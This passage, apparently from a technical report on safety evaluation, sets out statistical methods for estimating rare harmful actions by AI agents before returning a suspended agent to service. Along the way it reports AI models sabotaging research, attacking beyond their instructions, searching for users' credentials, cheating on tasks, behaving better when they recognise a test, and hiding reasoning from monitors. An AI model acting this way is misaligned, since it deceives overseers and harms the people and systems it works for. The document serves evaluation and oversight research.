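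Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to this problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their score is how far the target token leads or trails its strongest competitor, and they vary the model's internal state instead of its input. They tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which still leaves a standard error of about 48% at the lowest probability.

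The older importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned zero. One of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods takes *n* internal states apart and recombines the pieces into *n*² artificial states, treating the pieces as independent. It avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token and it needed more computation than recombination.

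Whether splitting or recombination is better depends on how serious an underestimate is compared with an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu score estimates with a formula in which a parameter, α, sets the penalty for each. At α = 1.5, the penalties for overestimating and underestimating by the same factor are about equal, and splitting scored better on two of the three models and roughly the same on the other. At α = 2, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is almost five times that for a tenfold overestimate, and recombination scored better. An operator deciding whether to return an agent that can do irreversible damage would be closer to the second case. Parulekar and Liu say that their method is not for formal safety certification, and they have not yet tested it on natural prompts, models of modern size or events that unfold over many steps.

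Any estimate over random inputs also depends on how the experimenter generates them. Eshra and colleagues build strings of 40 tokens using a second model, and changing that model shifted some results by up to a factor of 100. Nemotron Nano 9B, for instance, produced runaway responses to 54.5% of one set of inputs and 0.93% of another. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs in service would require inputs that follow the service profile, and the researchers do not present their figures as such estimates.

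### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

Small changes to an input can greatly alter the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one input is therefore weak evidence about the worst input the agent will meet in service.

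*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting the worst input from a small test set. It starts with each input's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny. The largest ones matter most, and the method assumes that they grow in a regular way as the number of inputs increases.

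To find the pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, 1 in 1,000 has −1.93, and 1 in 2 has 0.37. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations such as record floods, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of inputs above ψ often falls along a straight line:

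log(share of inputs with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n inputs, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. They then convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the highest of 1,000 elicitation probabilities is 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000. A line through those two points gives the following forecast.

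| Number of inputs | Score of the worst input | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (observed) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |

Every tenfold increase in inputs raises the score by 0.29, which is the same as multiplying −log p by three quarters. The forecast is sensitive to the few points it is based on. If the tenth-highest probability had been 3 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would be 4.8% instead of 2.1%.

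In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and tested whether the model chose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The table compares their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Each figure is the average error on a logarithmic scale, converted to a factor.

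| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test queries) | 19 | 330 |
| Probability of a misaligned answer under the worst system prompt, when no tested prompt passed 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 11 | 13,000 |

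Extrapolating from the highest scores clearly beats fitting a bell curve to the whole distribution. Its average error of 47 is still large, but 72% of its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad misses must account for much of that average. It underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a developer can calculate directly from the token probabilities. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Its forecasts of the worst query's probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and they correctly predicted whether that probability would pass 50% in three cases out of four.

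Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst of many inputs, using 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. Because the split was random, rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further, by factors of up to 900 in their main experiment.

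The straight line is plausible when the worst inputs are more extreme versions of the ones in the test, as with many phrasings of one request, but it has little justification when harm comes from a different kind of context. Agent B's bad context arises once in 8,000 runs, so a test with 1,000 inputs has only a 12% chance of including it. If the context is absent, the ten highest scores come from contexts where the failures have another cause, and the forecast will miss an 80% failure rate. Jones and colleagues also assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in service, and acknowledge that a small test may not reach the extreme part of the distribution.

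### Long runs, tools and graders

Importance sampling is harder for agents because the weight of a run is a product with one factor for every token generated. Suppose the agent's and the proposal's probabilities typically differ by 5% for each token, independently of the other tokens. For a 200-token answer, 1,000 weighted draws give about as much precision as 600 draws from an ideal proposal. For a 20,000-token run, a few enormous weights dominate the estimate, and no practical number of draws would be enough.

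An experimenter can limit the problem by using the proposal for only a few steps, because the remaining factors are all 1 once the run switches back to the original model. It may be better still to split the estimate at a recognisable risky step. Ordinary runs can estimate how often the agent reaches that step, and importance sampling can estimate how often it then takes the harmful action. If 1 run in 200 reaches the step and 1 in 10,000 of those ends in harm, the failure rate from this route is 1 in 2 million. Harm that occurs by other routes needs a separate estimate.

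Tools add no factors to the weight if the same action produces the same distribution of results under both models. The probabilities of those results cancel, so the experimenter only needs to run the tools, not calculate these probabilities. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations with a simulated user, but have tested their method only on single requests to models that do not write out their reasoning. The estimate would apply to the simulated environment, and the experimenter would have to keep the proposal model away from real systems because it is designed to cause harm.

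Steering also requires access to the model's weights, and calculating the ratio requires the probability of every token, including those in hidden reasoning. The model's developer has both, but a company that rents the model through an online service usually does not. Splitting needs less access. An operator who can save a run and its simulated surroundings partway through can continue it many times from there.

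Splitting still needs a measure of progress towards the harm. The five stages that AISI recorded in its simulated attacks could serve as levels for that kind of harm. For data deletion, levels might include gaining permission to delete and selecting the production system. Yang and colleagues explain that such precursors should be broad, because the estimate may entirely miss harmful runs that skip the precursor, whereas precursor runs that prove harmless only waste samples.

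Importance sampling also magnifies grading errors. In the database example, a real deletion drawn from the balanced proposal has a weight of 0.0002, and a harmless run has a weight of 2. If the grader mistakes one harmless run for a deletion in a sample of 1,000 runs, that run counts as much as 10,000 real deletions, and the estimated failure rate is 21 times too high. A person should therefore read every flagged run with a large weight.

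### Estimates for a return decision

For a tolerable context failure rate of 1%, the zero-failure test is simpler than any of these methods and needs only 299 clean runs. Special estimators become useful when the harm is severe enough to require a limit such as 1 in 10,000 in each of several hundred variants of the incident's context, because direct testing would then take about 30,000 clean runs per variant.

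Importance sampling could support a return decision now if the harmful action is short and well defined, such as a single tool call, and the developer can restart the agent just before it. The developer should first compare the estimates with direct counts in several variants, including some with failure rates close to the limit. If the two agree, importance sampling, which needs less compute, can cover the remaining variants. This would establish the failure rate only at that step, so the decision would also need evidence about how often the agent reaches that step and whether it can do the same harm in another way.

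High estimates are more reliable than low ones, because any failures the experimenter missed can only raise the rate. If an experimenter finds ten different harmful commands and the model's own probabilities for them add up to 0.3%, the failure rate in that context is at least 0.3%. This is enough to refuse the agent's return to service under a limit of 0.1%. A total of 0.003% would not be enough to approve it, because the experimenter may have missed harmful commands that are more likely.

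Estimates far below the range that anyone has checked by counting, such as 5 × 10⁻¹², should not be used as evidence that an agent meets a tolerable rate. Neither should forecasts of the worst input in service. These forecasts are typically off by a factor of 47, so a forecast of 0.1% does not show that the true figure is below 1%.

Both can still help to rank risks, as can estimates over artificial inputs. Eshra and colleagues tested Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B on the same two sets of inputs. The estimated rate of repetition for Qwen3.8-27B was 56 times higher on one set than on the other, but the two models ranked in the same order on both sets for both behaviours. Rankings can be wrong, however. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to predict which of two models would be better at finding harmful queries on a fixed budget. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, and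 in 79% of those where the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100. That is accurate enough to help an operator decide which contexts to prioritise for direct testing, but not to justify leaving the others untested.

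## What red-teaming can and cannot show

Red-teaming looks for new inputs, whereas forecasts and rankings start from inputs that someone already has. A person or another model tries different instructions, tools and situations on the agent, follows up whatever seems promising, and stops when the agent does something harmful or the budget runs out. A successful search proves that a failure exists, because it produces a context in which the agent takes the harmful action, but it does not measure how often that context arises in service.

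### Success rates under search

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often cannot compare two such rates, because each rate depends on the attacker's assumed goals and resources, on the judge, and on how testers combine repeated tries. For example, if an attack works on 1% of tries, a tester who groups every 100 tries into one attempt, and counts it as successful if any try works, will report a rate of about 63% for the same agent.

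A success rate is even weaker evidence of how often an agent will do harm in service. In Anthropic's rebuilt capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions that draw out this harm, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in real use. If one service run in 100 met them, a 31% failure rate under those conditions would mean harm in about 1 run in 320. If one in a million did, it would mean harm in about 1 run in 3.2 million. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses its audit scores only to compare models, because the absolute values depend on an arbitrary and adversarial mix of prompts.

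If people attack the agent in the same ways as the red team once it is back in service, the red team's success rate approximates the agent's failure rate under attack. The operator still has to estimate how many runs will be attacks.

### When a search finds nothing

Let b be the operator's belief, before the search, that the agent has a fault, such as a context failure rate above the tolerable one. Let d be the search's detection power, the probability that it finds the fault if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the belief after a search that finds nothing:

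belief after = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)

| Belief before the search | After a clean search with 90% power | After a clean search with 30% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 80% | 29% | 74% |

An operator whose agent has just done something harmful probably starts near the bottom row, where a clean search with 30% power changes the operator's belief very little. If nobody knows the detection power, it could be close to zero, and a clean search could leave that belief almost unchanged.

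A skilled red team may also get harmful actions out of an agent that is acceptable for return to service. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) accounts for this by multiplying the odds of a fault by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) when a search finds no harm, where q₁ is the chance that the search gets a harmful action out of a faulty agent and q₀ is the same chance for an acceptable one. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a clean search lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 10%. If q₀ is instead 85%, the probability falls only to 40%.

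Kaur also warns against counting every probe as a trial. A tester who sends 100 probes, choosing each in light of the last answer, has completed one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different tester or random seed. Seven independent clean searches with 30% power would be slightly stronger evidence than one with 90% power. But if 30% power means that the method always finds the same three faults in ten and never the other seven, repeating it adds no evidence and the belief stays at 41%.

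### Measured detection power

Measuring detection power requires a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches catch them. A few research teams have published figures.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A separate investigator agent worked out what was wrong with a deliberately flawed model in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs.

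*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An investigator agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and one correct guess was enough to count as a success.

Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work openly and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a human researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

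The last column of the table applies the formula to an operator who starts at 50%, ignoring false alarms.

| Search | Faults found | Belief after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 | 23% |
| The same work, one investigator run | 13% | 47% |
| The same work, many runs pooled | 42% | 37% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% | 39% |
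| The same agent with its best extra tool | 58.0% | 30% |
| The same agent on the hardest models, average over tools | 22.2% | 44% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Agent and human together | 3 of 3 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is too optimistic, because three successes out of three are compatible with a detection power as low as 29% at 95% confidence. Human review still helped. Summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent's overall report missed two of the three saboteurs among thousands of transcripts with minor misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

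These figures may not carry over to a suspended agent. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a stronger one would probably find more, but they also suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than those that emerge on their own. Detection also varied greatly with the behaviour. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64. A search's average power can therefore be a poor guide to its power to detect the fault of concern.

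In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This variant served as a positive control, showing that the scenario can expose at least one kind of fault. However, none of eight production models attacked, so the scenario missed the disposition of Mythos 5, the worst production model that Anthropic tested.

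### AISI's sabotage evaluation

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models in 2026. Each model worked as a research agent inside a simulated AI company, in 297 scenarios that varied the purpose of the research, its method and whether it threatened the model's continued operation. No model sabotaged the research unprompted. By the rule of three, 297 runs without sabotage would put the sabotage rate below about 1% if the scenarios were drawn independently from the situations a model meets in service.

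*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI built an earlier version of the test. The researchers combined settings of a few factors, and chose some research purposes because earlier models had reacted unusually to similar ones. Another model, the evaluator, played the user and the tools. If the tested model refused or suspected a test, the evaluator could roll the conversation back and try a different approach, so one scenario could contain several dependent attempts.

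Scenarios designed to tempt a model might overstate the rate of sabotage in service, and scenarios that omit the trigger would understate it. The 297 clean results cannot show which error is larger. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of escaping detection. They also had no confirmed sabotage from their own tests to use as a positive control when tuning their automated grader.

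Refusals also make the count harder to interpret, because a model that declines a task has little opportunity to sabotage it. Two of the four models in the earlier round often declined the research tasks. The two newest models in the 2026 round almost never refused, so their clean results are better evidence.

AISI then ran a different test, in which a separate model wrote realistic histories of an agent sabotaging research. AISI cut these histories off at various points and gave them to the tested models as their own past work. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

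Mythos Preview's failure rate rose from 0% to 7% because the second test began in contexts that the first had not covered. Suppose one service run in 1,000 starts in such a context. A 7% failure rate there would add about 1 harmful run in 14,000, and 297 runs drawn at random from service would include none of these failures 98% of the time. UK AISI suggests that such contexts could arise when one model takes over work that another has begun. It is unclear whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it in untested contexts.

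The zero for Opus 4.7 is more informative in the second test than in the first, because three other models committed sabotage in the second test. Detection still depends on what the graders can see. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning conflicted with what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview also continued sabotage most often, and a reviewer who reads only the outputs would be most likely to miss its sabotage.

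### Failure types nobody has seen

An operator can estimate how much remains undiscovered if the test runs come at random from the service profile. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

chance that the next run shows a new type of failure ≈ types seen exactly once / number of runs

Suppose 2,000 runs produce 40 failures of ten types. Four types appear 18, 9, 5 and 2 times, and six appear once each. The estimated chance that another run will fail in a new way is 6/2,000, or 0.3%, because if we set aside each run in turn, exactly six have a type of failure that does not appear in the other 1,999. Even if the operator repaired all ten known types perfectly, we would still expect about 1 run in 330 to fail in a new way.

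The estimate can be far from the truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error after n runs is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n). For 2,000 runs at 95% confidence, the bound is 11 percentage points.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a tighter upper limit on the chance of seeing a new type of failure, which a tester can check after every run without weakening the guarantee. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures a model had sorted into 538 types. The chance of a new type began at around 15%, and the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10%. The limit counts trivial and disastrous failures equally. It also depends on what counts as new. They suggest counting a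 failure as new if the existing repairs would not have prevented it, which is a sensible rule for a return decision.

A context may also come up in testing too rarely to be informative. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate to cover every state observed fewer than a chosen number of times. An operator who wants to support a limit of 1% in each context might set that number at 299.

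All these estimates assume that runs are independent draws from a fixed mix of contexts, and red-teaming violates that assumption. Suppose a tester in the example above deliberately reproduces each of the six types that had been seen only once. No type then has a count of one, so the estimate drops to zero, even though the tester has learned nothing about undiscovered types.

Software testers have met this problem in fuzzing, where they feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) uses the Good-Turing estimate to help testers decide when to stop. In one example, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. Many fuzzing tools, however, keep the inputs that reach new code and build further inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard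 estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for such tools, and that a tester might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) found that Good-Turing can also overestimate the risk, when it counts related pieces of code as separate discoveries. A tester who relied on it would take seven times longer to stop than one who used the paper's own estimator.

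Li and colleagues' method can correct for a tester who deliberately oversamples risky tasks. If a kind of task is ten times as common in the test as in service, each new failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. This correction requires knowing both frequencies, but a red-teamer who invents a situation on the spot does not know how often it would occur in service.

### The gap in Anthropic's audits

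Anthropic's pre-release audits had never combined mixed signs of realism with a task that had no permitted solution, and the company concedes that it had no warning from them of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It had found milder misalignment in the audits, including a case in which Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials. Red-teaming had therefore shown that these models could act recklessly, but not how much harm this could cause in an untested context.

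Gaps of this kind are hard to close because they lie in combinations of features. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scenario form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a team that tests each feature separately covers none of them. Some published coverage measures would not reveal such gaps. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories a search activates, but a search can reach all six while missing most of the contexts in each.

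Anthropic has since added a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and it thinks other gaps probably remain. The new test should help catch a repeat of these incidents, but it provides much weaker evidence about failures that arise from a different combination of conditions.

### What a search is good for

Red-teaming can find a bad context much faster than random testing. Agent B, whose failures all come from one rare context, would fail on average once in 10,000 random runs. A tester who suspects the right feature can build that context directly and will probably see the harm on the first or second try, which gives the operator a context worth replaying.

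A search can also refute a claim of repair. One reproduced failure disproves the claim that a repair has made the harm impossible. If the claim is only that the failure rate is below 1% in every identifiable context, the tester should rerun the context where the search found a failure and count only the new runs. If the failure rate there were 1%, three failures in ten new runs would have a probability of about 1 in 9,000.

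The operator and the red team should agree beforehand on which contexts count. Otherwise, if a failure needs a situation that no customer or attacker would create, the operator could reasonably object that a determined tester can make any agent fail. That objection is weaker when the search seldom succeeds against acceptable agents. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of faulty agents and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds no failures, that is as much evidence that the agent is acceptable as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, when the benchmark is used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000.

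The suspended agent can serve as a positive control. Before repairing it, the operator can isolate it from real systems and give it to a red team that knows nothing about the incident. If the team does not find the fault, a clean result from the same team after the repair is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If an automated search finds the fault in nine of ten independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of finding that fault in one attempt is 55% to almost 100%.

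## Whether test behaviour predicts behaviour in service

A clean test record supports an agent's return only if the agent would behave the same way in service. Its behaviour may differ because the tests used a different mix of contexts from service, or because the agent recognised the test and acted differently.

### Matching the service profile

The simplest way to match the service profile is to draw test contexts at random from service logs. Every run then counts equally, and the formula for the zero-failure test applies unchanged. But most random draws come from common contexts, so testers often choose the contexts themselves and reweight the results. They multiply the measured failure rate in each kind of context by that kind's share of service runs, then add up the products.

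Suppose an operator tests a database agent in this way.

| Context | Share of service runs | Test runs | Failures | 95% upper limit on the context failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 90% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Moving data between systems | 9.9% | 2,000 | 4 | 0.46% |
| Recovery after a failed backup | 0.1% | 0 | no data | 100% |

The raw failure rate is 4 in 3,000, or 1 in 750. That overstates the danger, because data moves make up two thirds of the test but only a tenth of service. After reweighting to match service, the two tested contexts contribute 0.099 × 0.2%, or about 1 failure in 5,000.

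The failure rate in recovery could be anything from 0 to 100%, so recovery could add up to 1 in 1,000 to the overall failure rate, making it six times the reweighted estimate. An operator who limits only the overall rate can allow for this by assuming that every recovery fails. That approach does not work if the operator also allows at most 1% in any identifiable context. An agent that destroyed data in every recovery would have produced the same test results, and ten times as many runs in the same mix would not rule this out.

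If the 3,000 runs were drawn at random from the logs, about three would be recoveries, and three clean recoveries leave an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate in that context. It is better to use the logs to weight each context by how often it occurs, and to test the rare context on purpose. After 299 clean recoveries, the upper limit is 1%, and recoveries add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate.

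Test behaviour can predict behaviour in service only for contexts that someone has listed. A log of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing a context that arises, on average, once in 10,000 runs. Logs also record the work the agent did before its suspension, which may differ from the work it will do afterwards.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI builds tests from logs. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after each one. The model awaiting release then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate in service. After release, the researchers apply the same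 grading model to real traffic and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

The researchers studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tools. They improved the method after the release but finalised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

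Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that had already caused misbehaviour. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, and the older tests predicted 7.

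A forecast that reused the previous model's rates was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no more accurate on average. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. This is encouraging for a suspended agent, because a repair is meant to change the failure rate.

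The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. An operator who tolerated 1 failure in 10,000 replies and relied on this forecast would have approved a model that failed once in 2,800.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the production software, not to changes in what users asked. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. An operator can check for a mismatch by running the unrepaired agent on its own logs and comparing the rate of a common failure with its known rate in service. If the rates differ, the test environment needs fixing before the operator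 uses it to judge the repair.

The method is also less likely to detect rarer failures. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the researchers could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in 35,000 replies, and this assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears ten times. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results could help, but not if the harm depends on a new tool absent from the old conversations.

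Agents are also hard to test because their actions depend on files and systems outside the conversation. It is often impossible to rebuild all of these exactly, and connecting the agent to the real ones would risk the harm under study. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a judging model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge, or the tested agent itself, might still notice a difference.

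*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement at Nubank, a digital bank, where stand-ins replace all tools that change anything. These simulations caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them, but they do not test side effects or lasting changes. For an agent suspended over a deletion, a stand-in can show whether the agent issues the command again, but not how it would behave in a system that its own earlier actions had damaged.

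### When the agent recognises the test

Even with the right mix of contexts, test recognition can make the measured rate wrong. If s is the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, then

observed rate = s × rate when recognised + (1 − s) × rate when not recognised

Suppose an agent never does harm when it recognises a test, but does harm in 5% of other runs. If it never mistakes service for a test, its failure rate in service is 5%. The table shows how it would fare in the 299-run test for a limit of 1%.

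| Share of test runs recognised | Observed rate | Chance of passing | Highest service rate that 299 clean runs leave plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1 in 4.6 million | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 22% | 10% |
| 96% | 0.2% | 55% | 25% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 86% | about 100% |

If the agent recognises 96% of its tests, the operator needs about 7,500 clean runs to support a limit of 1% in service.

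Agents also sometimes take real work for a test. Let t be the share of service runs in which this happens. If the agent's two failure rates are the same in tests and in service, the error in the test result is

observed rate − service rate = (s − t) × (rate when recognised − rate when not recognised)

The error disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspecting one doesn't change what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) calls the second property evaluation invariance.

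Williams and colleagues provide evidence on the first factor, s − t, for GPT-5.2. When asked to classify transcripts, the model labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from production. Its unprompted reasoning mentioned an alignment test much less often, in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in traditional alignment tests and 0.018% in production. On these two measures and a third, the simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of production. Tests built from logs therefore seem to remove most of this gap, at least for ordinary chat.

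In AISI's hundred simulated cybersecurity scenarios, asking the model directly also gave a much higher rate of test recognition than reading its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included alignment testing. The 2% excludes any recognition the model did not write down, and the 45% may include recognition prompted by the question.

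Later Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say with confidence whether better alignment or more recognition explains the fall. They think recognition may partly explain Opus 5.5's improvement in their replays of the July incident, because models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, which would normally put its attack rate in such scenarios below 1%. If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those only because it recognised them, the remaining 30 runs would put the limit at 10%.

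UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility is weaker than believing it, so the table's 96% row is close to a worst case for this model. A Chinese news report on the same work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon included a remark that the evaluators were reading it.

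The second factor, how recognising a test affects behaviour, gets less attention. cheema criticises Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 for neglecting it. In 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema argues that the system card reports little or nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

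Experimenters can measure how signs of a test affect an agent's behaviour by adding or removing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

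The 34% may be too low. If Fable 5.2 recognised half of the unlabelled runs as tests, and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 61% of the others. Experiments that reduce recognition are therefore more informative than ones that add it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes work in which removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

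Most estimates of s rely on what the agent writes in its reasoning. That evidence is getting weaker, so a count of written suspicions is best treated as a minimum. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

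### When the agent thinks nothing is real

An agent can also fail more often when it recognises that it is being tested. If it believes its surroundings are invented, it may conclude that nobody can come to harm, and a simulated test will then overstate its failure rate in service. In Anthropic's replays, its research model stopped or continued depending on a prefilled claim about whether the situation was real.

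Järviniemi and colleagues count two beliefs separately: that the task is a test of alignment, and that the websites or tool results are fake. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from their main results for the incident replay because they could not be confident how to interpret its behaviour there. They kept it in the hundred-scenario evaluation, where its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

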